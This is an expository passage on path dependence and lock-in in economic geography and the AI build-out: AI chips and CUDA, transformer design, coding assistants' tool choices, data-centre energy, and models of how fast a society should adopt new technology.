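Natural experiments can show that an event had lasting effects, but they can't show what will happen in another three centuries. Allen and Donaldson built a model to examine this. In their model, each place has natural advantages for producing goods and for living in, and its residents change both. Current residents may make one another more productive, but they also crowd the housing. Residents from fifty years earlier left behind houses, parks and sewers.

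Allen and Donaldson estimated these effects for 4,975 parts of the United States, using data at fifty-year intervals from 1800 to 2000. The figures in the table are elasticities, so 0.31 means that a place whose population was 10% larger fifty years ago is about 3% more attractive to live in today.

| Effect on the place | Of people living there now | Of people living there fifty years earlier |
|---|---|---|
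| Productivity | 0.19 | −0.04 |
| Attractiveness to residents | −0.26 | 0.31 |

Population and productivity influence each other, so the researchers needed changes that affected only one of them directly. Air conditioning made hot places more bearable, which drew people there for reasons other than wages. The rise of soya farming made some land more valuable, which drew people there for work. The separation is imperfect because air conditioning also helps people work in offices and factories.

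If we leave out the links between places, the model reduces to a simple rule:

log population now = natural advantages + φ × log population fifty years ago.

The number φ measures how much of a past difference survives each half-century. With Allen and Donaldson's values for how readily people switch between goods from different places and between places to live, it is

φ = (8 × (−0.04) + 9 × 0.31) ÷ (3.25 − 8 × 0.19 + 9 × 0.26) ≈ 0.6.

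A place that loses 10% of its people to a temporary shock is therefore about 6% smaller after fifty years than it would otherwise have been, 4% smaller after a century and 1.4% smaller after two. The effect is persistent but not path dependent, because it keeps shrinking toward zero.

Path dependence arises when the combined benefits of present and past population are strong enough to outweigh crowding. Allen and Donaldson illustrate this with three identical places. When past population has no effect on productivity, people end up evenly divided whatever the starting pattern. When its effect is 0.2, most people end up in one place, and a tiny initial lead determines which. This can happen even when φ is well below 1, because φ ignores trade and migration between places.

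The natural experiments suggest that the rate of 0.6 does not hold everywhere. Japan's cities recovered in fifteen years, much faster than the model implies for American places. But Michael Peters's study of refugees whom the authorities settled in different parts of West Germany after the war found that 0.88 of the effect on population remained after fifty years. The portage towns' lead did not fade at all, although it came from many decades of portage trade rather than a single shock.

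### How much the wrong place costs

Allen and Donaldson also asked what would have happened if American places had had different luck around 1900, when electricity and the motor car were changing industry. They paired places of similar population, such as Buffalo and Cincinnati, and simulated a coin toss for each pair. If it came up heads, the two places swapped their underlying productivity in 1900, while everything else stayed the same. They repeated this a hundred times.

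The median American was better off in 2000 under the real history than in 75 of the 100 alternative histories. This measure includes the prospects of a person's descendants but gives them little weight. At the model's 6% yearly discount rate, the next generation counts about a twentieth as much as the present one. The median person was 8.4% better off than in the tenth-worst history and 2.1% worse off than in the tenth-best. These differences are meaningful, given that they come from reshuffling luck among similar places in one period.

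With the central estimates, these effects are close to zero by 2500, and by 3000 every simulated history has led to practically the same map. But other values within the statistical margin of error give a different outcome. If the effect of past population on productivity is 0.045 instead of −0.041, the real history and its hundred alternatives settle into three different permanent patterns. At the top of the range that Allen and Donaldson tried, there are eight patterns, and people in the best are nearly twice as well off as people in the worst. That contradicts James Rauch's suggestion, since the places in each pair had similar populations and the swaps were modest.

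The twofold figure is the least secure number in the study. It requires a value two standard errors above the best estimate, and it requires the natural advantages of every American place to stay fixed for a thousand years after 2000. The researchers call running the model that far forward "heroic". When they held conditions at their 1850 values, the model accounted for only 11% of the variation in local population change over the next 150 years. New shocks arrive all the time and may move people out of a bad pattern as easily as into one. The central estimate of 0.31, on which most of the persistence depends, is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about zero to more than 0.6.

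A historical case provides better evidence that a poor location can harm a town. In 2018 Guy Michaels and Ferdinand Rauch compared what became of Roman towns in Britain and France. Roman towns often stood on roads built for armies. When the western empire collapsed, town life in Britain almost ended, whereas many French towns survived. As towns revived in the Middle Ages, the British built theirs mostly in new places with better access to navigable water, while French towns more often stayed on Roman sites. The difference is still visible some fifteen centuries after the collapse.

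Staying put mattered because water was by far the cheapest way to move heavy goods. In both countries, towns without access to the coast grew more slowly between 1200 and 1800. Michaels and Rauch calculate that with better coastal access, the total population of French towns in 1800 would have been up to 20–30% larger. The upper end is generous because it assumes that towns in new places would have grown as fast as those already on the coast, and because food supply also limited the size of towns. Only about a tenth of the French lived in towns, so the upper end amounts to about 3% of the country's population.

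The French towns were in sensible places when the Romans built them, and nobody in the fifth century could have organised a move to the coast to benefit merchants in the fifteenth. In the nineteenth century, railways made overland freight cheap, which reduced the disadvantage of being far from the coast, so the French did not have to move their towns.

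## Chips, software and power plants in the AI build-out

The AI systems now under construction combine parts with very different lifetimes. Companies replace AI chips within a few years. Programmers have used software from Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, since 2007. A gas power station can run for thirty years or more. Any of these could narrow later users' choices, but some do so much more than others.

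### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the title term for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks, programs that learn from data by adjusting many internal values called weights. Researchers had worked out most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the field did not widely accept neural networks until the 2010s.

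Hooker blames much of the delay on computers. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in an ordinary computer, is good at carrying out complicated instructions one after another. But data reach it from memory through a narrow channel, and a neural network with many layers has to multiply far more numbers than this channel can supply. Several groups built special chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but they had too few customers to pay for improving them.

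Chipmakers designed graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw images for video games, which requires many simple calculations at once. In the 2000s researchers found that this also suited neural networks. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to recognise cats in images. According to Hooker, another group did the same task a year later with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Gamers had paid for most of the improvement in GPUs, much as buyers of cameras and phones did for the batteries in electric cars.

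This history shows that unsuitable hardware can hold back a good idea for decades. It is weaker evidence of permanent lock-in, because neural networks succeeded once a suitable chip existed. Hooker thinks the danger has grown since then, because chip makers now design for the calculations today's neural networks need. She cites the capsule network, an image-recognition design that ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. She concedes that it is hard to say whether such an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

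### Why transformers suit GPUs

Nearly all of today's leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Earlier recurrent networks read the tokens in order, and each step needed the result of the previous one, so extra processors helped little with a long text.

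A transformer instead compares tokens with one another directly. For each token it calculates two lists of numbers, a query and a key. To score how much token B matters to token A, it multiplies A's query by B's key, number by number, and adds up the results. With 1,000 tokens and 64 numbers in each list, comparing all the tokens with one another takes a million scores and 64 million multiplications. No score depends on any other, so a GPU can compute thousands at once.

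The calculation also uses memory efficiently. The chip loads only 128,000 numbers and uses each one 1,000 times. This saves energy because fetching a number from a separate memory chip takes roughly a thousand times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it, according to figures in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026).

GPUs suit transformers less well when the model is writing. The model produces one token at a time, and for each one the chip has to load all the weights from memory and use them only once. It also has to reread the keys, and similar lists called values, for all the earlier tokens. With 128,000 tokens, the keys and values would take up 69 gigabytes in the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, about five times as much as the model's weights. In the slightly larger Llama 3 8B, groups of queries share keys and values, which cuts the total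 to 17 gigabytes. The Chinese company DeepSeek compresses them further. Patel and Singh call this series of changes a "hardware-driven trajectory" because engineers altered the models to suit the chips.

Chip makers have also altered their chips to suit the models. Nvidia added a component called the Transformer Engine in 2022, and start-ups such as Etched design chips specifically for transformers. The economics favour methods already in use. When Hooker was writing, a new chip typically cost 30 to 80 million dollars, took two or three years to develop, and was worth making only if it would be used for more than three years. So a designer has to predict what customers will be running five or six years later, and a method with no commercial users yet is a risky choice.

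Chips do adapt when enough customers want a feature. In 2020 Hooker expected later chips to support two ways of shrinking neural networks that existing hardware handled badly. One stores weights with fewer digits, and recent AI chips support low-precision arithmetic directly. The other removes unimportant weights. Patel and Singh report that chips can take advantage of the resulting gaps when they follow a regular pattern but still do poorly when they are irregular.

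Researchers have sometimes chosen methods that were less suited to the hardware. In *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026), Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues trace the history of image generators and conclude that chip design repeatedly followed model design instead of guiding it. Generative adversarial networks make an image in a single pass, whereas the diffusion models that displaced them remove noise over tens or hundreds of passes. On one test with small images, an adversarial network with 9.4 million weights scored about as well as diffusion models three to twelve times its size. Researchers moved to diffusion anyway because it was easier to train and gave better results on complex images. But both methods depend on multiplying large tables of numbers, which GPUs do well, so this history does not show what happens to methods that GPUs handle badly.

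### Whether AI research has narrowed

Researchers now use transformers for images and sound as well as text, for example by cutting a picture into 196 patches and treating each one like a word. In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026), an independent researcher, argues that they did so because GPUs made transformers the easiest choice, and that the field mistook this convenience for a discovery about intelligence. He points out that different brain regions have different structures, and that convolutional networks, an older design that assumes nearby pixels are related, performed strongly on images with a fraction of the data that later designs needed.

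The point about data shows a real drawback of using one design for everything. The comparison with the brain is weaker, because a computer need not divide its work as the brain does. Transformers may also have spread because they keep improving with more data, which is a merit of the design, although only fast chips make it possible to benefit from it.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), a paper on designing hardware and software together, gives text diffusion as an example of a method that specialised chips could cause researchers to neglect. It may be a poor example, because text diffusion models refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token, which suits GPUs well, and they usually use a transformer. The American start-up Inception began selling one in 2025 that runs on ordinary Nvidia chips.

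Other companies have partly moved away from transformers. IBM's Granite 4.0 models, released in 2025, combine transformer layers with a design called Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing every pair of tokens. Mamba's inventors wrote its main calculation to run well on GPUs. So the field can replace the transformer, at least in part, but successful replacements tend to suit the same chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) suggests that researchers could depend less on existing chips by writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before these are widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to make them.

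Few studies directly measure the variety of AI research. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos analysed the topics of AI papers and found that their diversity had stagnated in the preceding years. Research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic research and was more influential. These findings fit Hooker's account, but the study predates the chatbot boom and cannot separate the effect of chips from that of companies' money, data and commercial interests.

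### Nvidia's software and its rivals

CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, is the clearest case of an installed base in AI. Abraham and Okoli (2026) write in *Toward a Universal GPU Instruction Set Architecture* that CUDA programs need significant rewriting to run on chips from AMD, Intel or Apple. Portable programming tools often reach only 50% to 80% of the speed of code written for one maker's chips. At those speeds, a company needs 25% to 100% more chips to do the same work.

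Rewriting software for different chips is largely a one-off cost, so it matters much less to a large buyer. If a rival to Nvidia sells chips that do the same work for 30% less, and moving the software costs 50 million dollars, a company that spends a billion dollars a year on chips recovers the cost in two months. A company that spends 5 million a year would need over thirty years, so it stays with Nvidia unless somebody else pays for the software.

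The largest buyers have begun to move away from Nvidia. Google released the seventh generation of its own AI chip in November 2025, and Amazon began shipping its Trainium3 chip a month later. OpenAI made deals with AMD and with Broadcom, which helps companies design their own chips. But GPUs still account for roughly 80% of revenue from AI chips, and Patel and Singh cite a forecast that Nvidia will hold 70% to 75% of the market for the rest of the decade. These figures somewhat understate the use of rival chips, since Google and Amazon use many of their chips themselves.

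Smaller companies could benefit from the software that larger ones pay for. Most AI researchers write their programs in PyTorch, a free library that can already run on several makers' chips, although the fastest code still tends to be written for one maker's chips.

Abraham and Okoli go further and propose a standard set of instructions that any maker could build into its GPUs, as many companies do with the ARM instructions used in phones. They studied 16 chip designs from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple and found ten basic operations that all four makers support. They wrote three test programs using only these operations and ran them on one Nvidia chip and one Apple chip. In five of the six tests, the restricted version was at least 97% as fast as a version that used the maker's special features. In the sixth, which added up a long list of numbers on the Nvidia chip, it was 62.5% as fast.

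The test shows that a common standard is technically plausible, but not that it would compete with CUDA. For matrix multiplication, which matters most for AI, the comparison program reached only about 9% of the speed of Nvidia's own library, so matching that program was easy. Chipmakers would also have to adopt the standard, and Nvidia has the least reason to do so, as Katz and Shapiro's result about firms with large networks implies.

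Many older AI chips probably remain useful for more than three years because they can still earn money on less demanding work, so short chip lifetimes may do less to prevent lock-in than some people expect. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts a chip's useful life at one to three years, although companies spread its cost over five or six in their accounts. That range is based partly on an unnamed Google engineer's estimate of physical wear and partly on how quickly better chips appear.

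Whichever figure is right, replacing the chips does not replace the software platform they share. Nvidia has replaced its chips many times since 2007 while CUDA has stayed in use, just as Stephenson's gauge outlasted his track. But frequent replacement gives a buyer regular chances to switch to another supplier without scrapping working equipment, and in that respect a data centre is easier to convert than a railway.

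Kshirsagar is more worried about the companies that buy access to AI models. He argues that the accounts make AI services look cheaper to provide than they are, which lets the largest providers charge low prices while customers sign contracts and build the models into their systems. By the time the true costs appear, it may be too expensive for customers to leave. He cites Google's search engine, which most people kept as their default although alternatives were a few clicks away. He also describes a future in which customers switch easily, and says nobody yet knows which outcome will happen.

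The little evidence available is mixed. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in the AI company Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical managers in 2025 and found that only 11% had changed their model supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same one. Yet it also estimated that OpenAI's share of companies' model use had fallen from 50% to 25% since the end of 2023. Shares can shift this much even when few customers switch, because in a fast-growing market new customers and projects outweigh old ones, as they did for video recorders in 1977. Existing customers also find it fairly easy to try another supplier, because many suppliers accept requests in OpenAI's format.

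### Coding assistants and popular software

Programmers increasingly let AI write their code, and may also let it choose their tools. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, tested which tools eight language models choose when not told which to use. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date.

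In the first experiment, the models wrote Python programs for 525 tasks, three times each. The instructions required them to use at least one external library, a package of ready-made code, but did not name one. All eight models relied most on the same three popular libraries for handling data and drawing charts. One of these, NumPy, appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it. The pattern was similar when the researchers worded the requirement less strictly.

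Twist and colleagues also saw a lack of diversity in the total number of libraries each model used, which ranged from 32 to 39. This evidence is less convincing, because the reference solutions used only 34.

The researchers then asked each model for the first version of a new project, a hundred times per description. In the projects that needed a database, all eight models used the same library in at least 99% of their answers. For five kinds of project where speed matters and Python is a poor choice, such as a fast trading platform, the models still used Python in 58% of cases. They never used Rust, a newer language built for such work. When the researchers asked the models to rank the best tools, the rankings did not reliably predict which tools the models then used.

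These results show a strong bias in what the models produced, but not that it changed what people use. Professional programmers usually name the language, and an assistant working on an existing program has to follow what is already there. Suppose an established library is used in 70% of existing projects, assistants pick it 95% of the time, and programmers who choose for themselves pick it half the time. If 80% of new projects follow the assistant's choice, 86% of them will use the library and its overall share will grow. If only 20% do, 59% will use it and its share will fall. The library's share grows only if more than about 44% of new projects follow the assistant, and the study does not measure how often people accept the assistant's choice.

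Evidence on actual use gives some reason for doubt. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, reported that TypeScript overtook Python and JavaScript in August 2025 to become the language with the most contributors on the site. AI assistants were spreading quickly at the time, but TypeScript was already popular, and its close relation to JavaScript made the change easy.

Twist and colleagues warn of a vicious circle in which new models learn from code that older ones wrote. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, expects new path dependencies as AI takes over more software development, and emphasises who controls the AI systems and the knowledge needed to run them. Both are predictions that could come true. However, developers of AI models can also change how a model writes code through further training, which is much easier than persuading millions of typists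 to change keyboards.

### AI and the variety of science

A similar concern applies to scientific research. In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) compares science to a walker who always takes the steepest way down and stops in the nearest valley, although a deeper one may lie beyond the next ridge. Careers, textbooks and grants keep researchers working within familiar frameworks. He argues that AI could strengthen this lock-in by making existing methods more productive, so that scientists have more to lose by abandoning them. If software predicts well within one framework, for instance, few researchers will spend ten years developing another.

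AI systems also learn from existing research, so they might seem unable to suggest anything outside it. Mabrok gives five reasons for doubting this:

- The written record includes methods that scientists abandoned, and AI could match these with present problems.
- It also records failures, which may show where a framework breaks down.
- AI has no career to protect and no years of training in a single method.
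- It can manipulate mathematical structures without being tied to a familiar interpretation of them.
- It could develop a science from a different starting point, such as a physics based on Leibniz's idea of space instead of Newton's.

Mabrok argues all of this without measuring it. He says that the overwhelming majority of AI work in science reinforces existing paradigms, but he gives no count. The coding results also weaken his third reason. A language model has no career to protect, yet the models in those tests still favored what was already popular, probably because it was common in their training code.

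Better evidence comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans published in *Nature* in 2026. They analysed about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI-based research covered a range of topics nearly 5% narrower. The researchers suggest that AI draws people towards questions with plenty of data. The narrowing is modest, and most of the period they studied came before chatbots, so the study is weak evidence about the effects of newer systems. It also covers only the choice of topics, whereas Mabrok is concerned with whole frameworks.

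### Buildings and power stations

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital investments of about 725 billion dollars in 2026, up from 410 billion the year before (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. The consultancy McKinsey, cited by Kshirsagar, expects about 60% of spending on AI infrastructure to go to chips and other computing equipment, 25% to power and cooling, and 15% to construction. If those shares applied to the whole sum, about 290 billion dollars would go to power, cooling and buildings, which outlast the chips.

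A data centre building can last for decades, but its owner can fill it with different chips, or with computers that have nothing to do with AI. The location, grid connection and cooling system are harder to change, but they are useful for most kinds of computing.

Electricity is more of a concern. Patel and Singh cite a projection by the International Energy Agency (IEA) that data centres' consumption will roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 950 in 2030. In an earlier projection, the IEA expected renewables to meet about half of the growth, and gas and coal to supply much of the rest. Gui and Dai cite reports that American utilities have reopened closed fossil-fuel plants and commissioned new gas plants specifically for data centres. According to Global Energy Monitor, which tracks power projects, more than a third of the gas-fired capacity under development in the United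 States at the start of 2026 was intended for data centres. Developers had not begun building most of it, and some will probably never be built.

A one-gigawatt gas station running at 60% of its capacity emits about 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or around 60 million over thirty years. If data centres replace their chips every five years, the station will outlast six generations of them. It could also outlast the demand it was built for, and other customers might then have to help pay for it. Carbon lock-in of this kind does not depend on AI, but AI companies sometimes want power sooner than new solar farms and transmission lines can supply it.

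Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Maybe there is no AI bubble*, suggests that data centres could survive even if AI loses money, because he expects governments to rescue them for surveillance. He cites the car as a precedent. Many people in central Europe disliked cars until the 1930s, but governments built roads and removed the alternatives until it was hard to live without a car. The precedent shows that politics can entrench a technology before most people want it. The rescue is speculation, however, and a government that wanted surveillance would need only a fraction of the capacity now under construction.

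Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, also list path dependence among the ways AI could harm the environment. Their assessment for the German Informatics Society draws on published research and six interviews, and they describe the size of such risks as uncertain. They recommend requiring full life-cycle assessments before companies expand infrastructure on a large scale, while changing plans still costs little.

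### When more renewable power means more gas

A government that tries to avoid the problem by building enough renewable power for AI could still fail, as Gui and Dai's model shows. A policymaker first decides how much renewable capacity to make available to an AI developer. The developer then chooses how capable to make its system, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best that current methods allow. It uses the renewable power first because it is cheaper, and buys the rest from the grid, which Gui and Dai treat as fossil power.

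The result depends on whether the value of a better system grows faster than the energy it needs. A system of capability x needs k·x^(1+α) units of energy and is worth θ·x^λ to customers, so value grows faster when λ exceeds 1 + α. Suppose a frontier system needs 100 units of energy, and energy use rises with the square of capability. Renewable energy costs 0.5 a unit and grid energy costs 1. In the first case below, value rises with the cube of capability and reaches 80 at the frontier. In the second, value is proportional to capability and reaches 100 at the frontier.

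| Renewable energy available | Value grows faster than energy: total use (from the grid) | Value grows more slowly than energy: total use (from the grid) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (0) | 25 (25) |
| 20 | 0 (0) | 25 (5) |
| 40 | 40 (0) | 40 (0) |
| 42 | 100 (58) | 42 (0) |
| 100 | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |

In the first case, 40 units of renewable energy are enough to run a moderately capable system without grid energy. Two more units make it profitable to expand to the frontier, so the developer buys another 58 units from the grid. In the second case, extra renewable energy first replaces grid energy and then lets the developer expand without it.

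In Gui and Dai's model, a policymaker may stop adding renewable capacity early and accept continued emissions, an outcome they call the adaptation trap. More capable AI helps people adapt to climate change, for example through better forecasts, so it becomes more valuable as the climate worsens. Once there is enough renewable capacity to make frontier AI profitable, building more only replaces grid power, and the last units are the most expensive. Cheaper renewable energy does not necessarily prevent the trap. In one example, AI that cuts the cost of renewable investment by about 10% makes the trap appear at a lower level of climate damage.

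Gui and Dai also put approximate real figures into the model. In the case based on the United States, value grows much faster than energy use, and renewable power reserved for AI meets only 0.6% of AI's power demand. Fossil power would have to cost almost four times as much before renewable capacity again limited the developer's choice. In the case based on China, renewable power meets about 72% of demand, but this falls to 45% if customers value AI 5% more. Gui and Dai present these cases as illustrations. Their estimate of how value grows rests on three yearly observations per region, and other estimation methods can reverse the result for China and the European Union, though not for the United States.

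Gui and Dai call the outcome a form of lock-in, but it differs from the cases Arthur and David studied. The model covers a single period and has no accidents, learning or old equipment, so emissions depend only on present costs and preferences. If a government made fossil power expensive enough, the developer in the model would change its plans at once, but a real utility that had just built a gas-fired power station for that developer would still own the station.

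## Whether faster growth hardens or loosens lock-in

Many people expect AI to speed up economic growth, and spending on data centres is already growing much faster than the economy. Fast growth strengthens lock-in because people commit to more equipment before they have had time to judge it, but it also weakens lock-in because whatever they have built so far soon becomes a small part of the total.

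### Less time to discover a mistake

In Arthur's random-walk model, faster adoption brings lock-in sooner. The 600 adoptions in the worked example take twenty years at a steady 30 a year, but a little over four years if yearly adoptions start at 30 and double each year.

This wouldn't matter if people learned about technologies proportionally faster, but some knowledge takes a fixed time to arrive. Nobody can find out in four years how a reactor vessel behaves after thirty, or how a new way of teaching six-year-olds affects them as adults. Public decisions are slow too. Sweden switched to driving on the right twelve years after its referendum on the change. Suppose a machine has a fault that shows only after five years, and its makers sell 100 in the first year. If sales grow by 3% a year, people own about 530 when the fault appears. If sales double every year, they own 3,100.

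Buyers also have little reason to find out whether a neglected technology is better. Arthur assumed that they know what each technology yields. Suppose instead they know that A yields 10, but only that B yields either 13 or 6, with equal chances. B's average is 9.5, so every buyer takes A. The first buyer to try B would lose 0.5 on average, but there is an even chance that the trial would show all later buyers how to gain 3. The trial is worthwhile for society if even one buyer comes afterwards, but no buyer would choose to make it.

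Cowan (1991), in *Tortoises and Hares*, studied this problem with a central authority that controls the order in which a society tries technologies of unknown merit. He found that central control can raise the expected value of the whole series of choices, but one technology still comes to dominate, and it isn't necessarily the best. In *Backing the Wrong Horse*, a thesis with a very similar model, the authority uses one technology in each period, and every technology improves with use. The authority can choose wrongly because a good technology may do badly in its first few trials, and each further use of its rival increases what the authority would give up by trying the good one again.

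The thesis also simulated technologies that improve faster with use. The market then settled sooner and was more likely to settle on an inferior technology. In Arthur's model, where buyers know the payoffs, strengthening increasing returns equally for both types of buyer changed how soon the market settled, but not each technology's odds of winning. The difference suggests that faster improvement does the most harm when people are still learning which technology is better, though simulations of one model cannot establish this in general.

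When adoption is fast, a market can lock in the worse technology before even a well-run trial identifies the better one. Suppose that A initially pays 10 and B pays 13, that a one-year test will prove B's payoff, and that each adoption of A or B adds 0.01 to that technology's payoff. If 100 buyers a year choose A during the test, A pays 11 when the test ends, and buyers can still move to B. With 1,000 buyers a year, A pays 20 by then and B still pays 13. No buyer would gain by switching, although later buyers would each have been 3 better off if the market had started with B.

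Faster research widens the gap between technologies in the same way, which makes a delay much more expensive to correct but shortens the correction. In the 2012 model of clean and dirty research, with the leading technology improving by 2% a year, a ten-year delay raised the subsidy that clean research needed, measured as a multiple of its normal reward, by about a third. At 20% a year, the same delay would make that multiple about eleven times as large. The catch-up would take about 14 years instead of 45, because the clean technology would also improve by 20% a year once the scientists had moved to it.

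Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models two competing research paths whose harms are uncertain and finds a motive to put more research into a harmful technology instead of diversifying as insurance. In his model, the best way to regulate depends on how large the potential harm is compared with the benefits.

### A case for starting slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) asked how fast a society should adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to be harmful. Their example is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to withdraw even if they were found to harm learning.

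In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. There is some chance that the new technology will cause a disaster, meaning that its use starts to do damage. Each sector using it then has some chance of being unable to go back to the old one. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will come, so people can learn by waiting.

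If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should adopt it when

N − O > p × η × [O ÷ (ρ − g(O)) + (δ − 1) × N ÷ (ρ − g(N))].

Here O and N are the sector's yearly output with the old and new technologies, and g(O) and g(N) are their growth rates. The yearly chance of the disaster, given what people know so far, is p, the chance that the sector cannot go back is η, and the discount rate is ρ. The yearly damage is δ times the new technology's output. The left side is what the sector gains this year by adopting the new technology. The right side is the chance of getting stuck this year, multiplied by what the sector would then lose, which is the old technology's output for ever plus any damage beyond what the new technology produces.

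Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that, when the damage is large, a faster-growing technology should eventually spread more slowly. The divisions in the formula convert a growing yearly amount into its value today. At a discount rate of 4%, an amount growing by 2.6% a year is worth 71 times its first-year value, and one growing by 3.8% is worth 500 times. The faster growth therefore makes permanent damage about seven times as large in today's value, while this year's gain from adopting increases only gradually. Waiting also sacrifices relatively little, because most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future.

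To illustrate this, they assumed that the old technology grows by 2% a year and that there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever come. If one is coming, the average wait is 20 years. When it came, half the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it and suffer damage of one to five times their output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. The first sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology earlier, after about 9 years compared with 18 for the slower one, but the most dangerous sectors should wait much longer.

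Firms would adopt faster than this, because they bear only part of the damage. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, a firm bears the square root of the social damage, so if the damage is four times its output, the firm bears only twice its output. All sectors would then have adopted after roughly 30 years with the slower technology and 40 with the faster one. Sectors can also adopt in the wrong order, if those where the technology harms society most are those where it harms firms least. A uniform tax cannot correct the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk has fallen.

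These results depend on several conditions. If the damage is smaller than the new technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, although gradual adoption is still best. The results also assume that people learn as much by waiting as by using the technology. If they learned mainly from use, a few sectors would have to go first, a possibility that Acemoglu and Lensman leave for later work. The technology must also grow more slowly than the discount rate, or its discounted benefits become infinite. With a 4% discount rate, the model therefore cannot cover the growth of 10% or 30% a year that some people expect from AI.

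The model also assumes a fixed chance of getting stuck, instead of deriving it from increasing returns. That chance would probably rise as a sector trained its staff and rebuilt its systems around the new technology, which strengthens the case for starting small. But it might fall if people planned how to reverse adoption. In a commentary adapted from a lecture, Gans (2024) recommends making AI adoption more reversible, perhaps by reforming institutions and infrastructure. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, cutting the chance of getting stuck from a half to a quarter would bring full adoption forward by about ten years.

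### How growth shrinks the installed base

One argument that faster growth loosens lock-in is that it makes old equipment a smaller share of the total. If the stock of equipment grows at a steady rate and nobody scraps anything, the share more than twenty years old is the stock of twenty years ago divided by the stock now. That share is about 55% at 3% annual growth (1 ÷ 1.03^20) and about one part in a million if the stock doubles every year (1 ÷ 2^20).

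| Yearly growth of the stock | Share over 5 years old | Share over 10 years old | Share over 20 years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 30% | 27% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

If owners do scrap old equipment, the shares are smaller still. So in a fast-growing economy, people who regret what their predecessors built twenty years ago may be able to replace all of it for a tiny fraction of what they already spend on new equipment.

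Fast growth also helps a neglected technology catch up. In the learning-curve example, the rival needed 500 units to match the incumbent. If all buyers moved to the rival, it would catch up in nearly 14 years where the total stock grows by 3% a year, and in seven months where the stock doubles every year. The extra cost of the rival's early units is the same in both markets, but it equals about nine years of spending in the slow market and less than a third of one year's spending in the fast one.

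Faster growth loosens lock-in only if new equipment doesn't have to match the old. When it must match, as with Stephenson's railway gauge, every new unit adopts the old standard. If 1,000 cars drive on the left and the number of cars doubles every year, there are about a million after ten years. The original cars are then about one in a thousand, but switching to the right would require all million drivers to change sides at the same time.

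The slow move to IPv6 shows on a large scale that a young installed base is not enough to loosen lock-in. The internet had tens of millions of users at most in the mid-1990s and now has several billion, so almost all of its users joined after IPv6, the better addressing system, already existed.

A larger group of users gains more from a better standard, so growth in the number of users does not by itself make the reversal inequality harder to satisfy. The cost of developing the alternative is roughly fixed, so it matters less as the group grows. But getting everyone to switch together becomes harder.

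### History and expectations

Users might be able to switch together without anybody organising it if each expects the others to switch. Krugman (1989), in *History vs. Expectations*, asked when such expectations can overcome a market's history. He noticed a gap in the usual account, in which people drift towards whichever option currently pays more. If they move only gradually, moving must be costly, and people who face that cost will consider their future earnings. With increasing returns, those earnings depend on where everybody else is going.

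In Krugman's model, workers choose between two industries. One pays a fixed wage. The other pays a wage that rises with the number of people working there, which exceeds the fixed wage only once that number passes a tipping point. The whole workforce may end up in either industry. Moving costs each worker more when many others are moving at the same time, so the workforce shifts gradually.

He found that beliefs can decide the outcome only if

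r² < 4βγ,

where r is the interest rate, β measures how strongly the wage rises with the number of workers, and γ measures how quickly workers can move. If the condition fails, the starting position settles everything. An economy just below the tipping point moves steadily away from it, and all the workers end up in the fixed-wage industry. If the condition holds, there is a range around the tipping point, which Krugman calls the overlap, from which the economy can go either way. A workforce that starts a little below the tipping point can still cross it, because workers accept lower wages now in the belief that others will follow, and when the others do follow, the belief proves correct.

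At a high interest rate, workers care little about future wages, and so about where others will be in ten years. If β is small, what others do hardly affects a worker's wage. If γ is small, wages will stay near their present level for a long time whatever people believe, so workers follow present wages. With β at 1 and an interest rate of 10%, Krugman's overlap exists only if γ is above 0.0025, and it grows as γ rises until it covers every possible starting position.

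Krugman expected similar results for the technologies that Arthur and David studied. If he was right, users who can switch quickly might abandon an established standard just because they expect others to, and stronger network effects would make this easier. Strong network effects usually tighten lock-in, but here they also increase users' gains from moving together.

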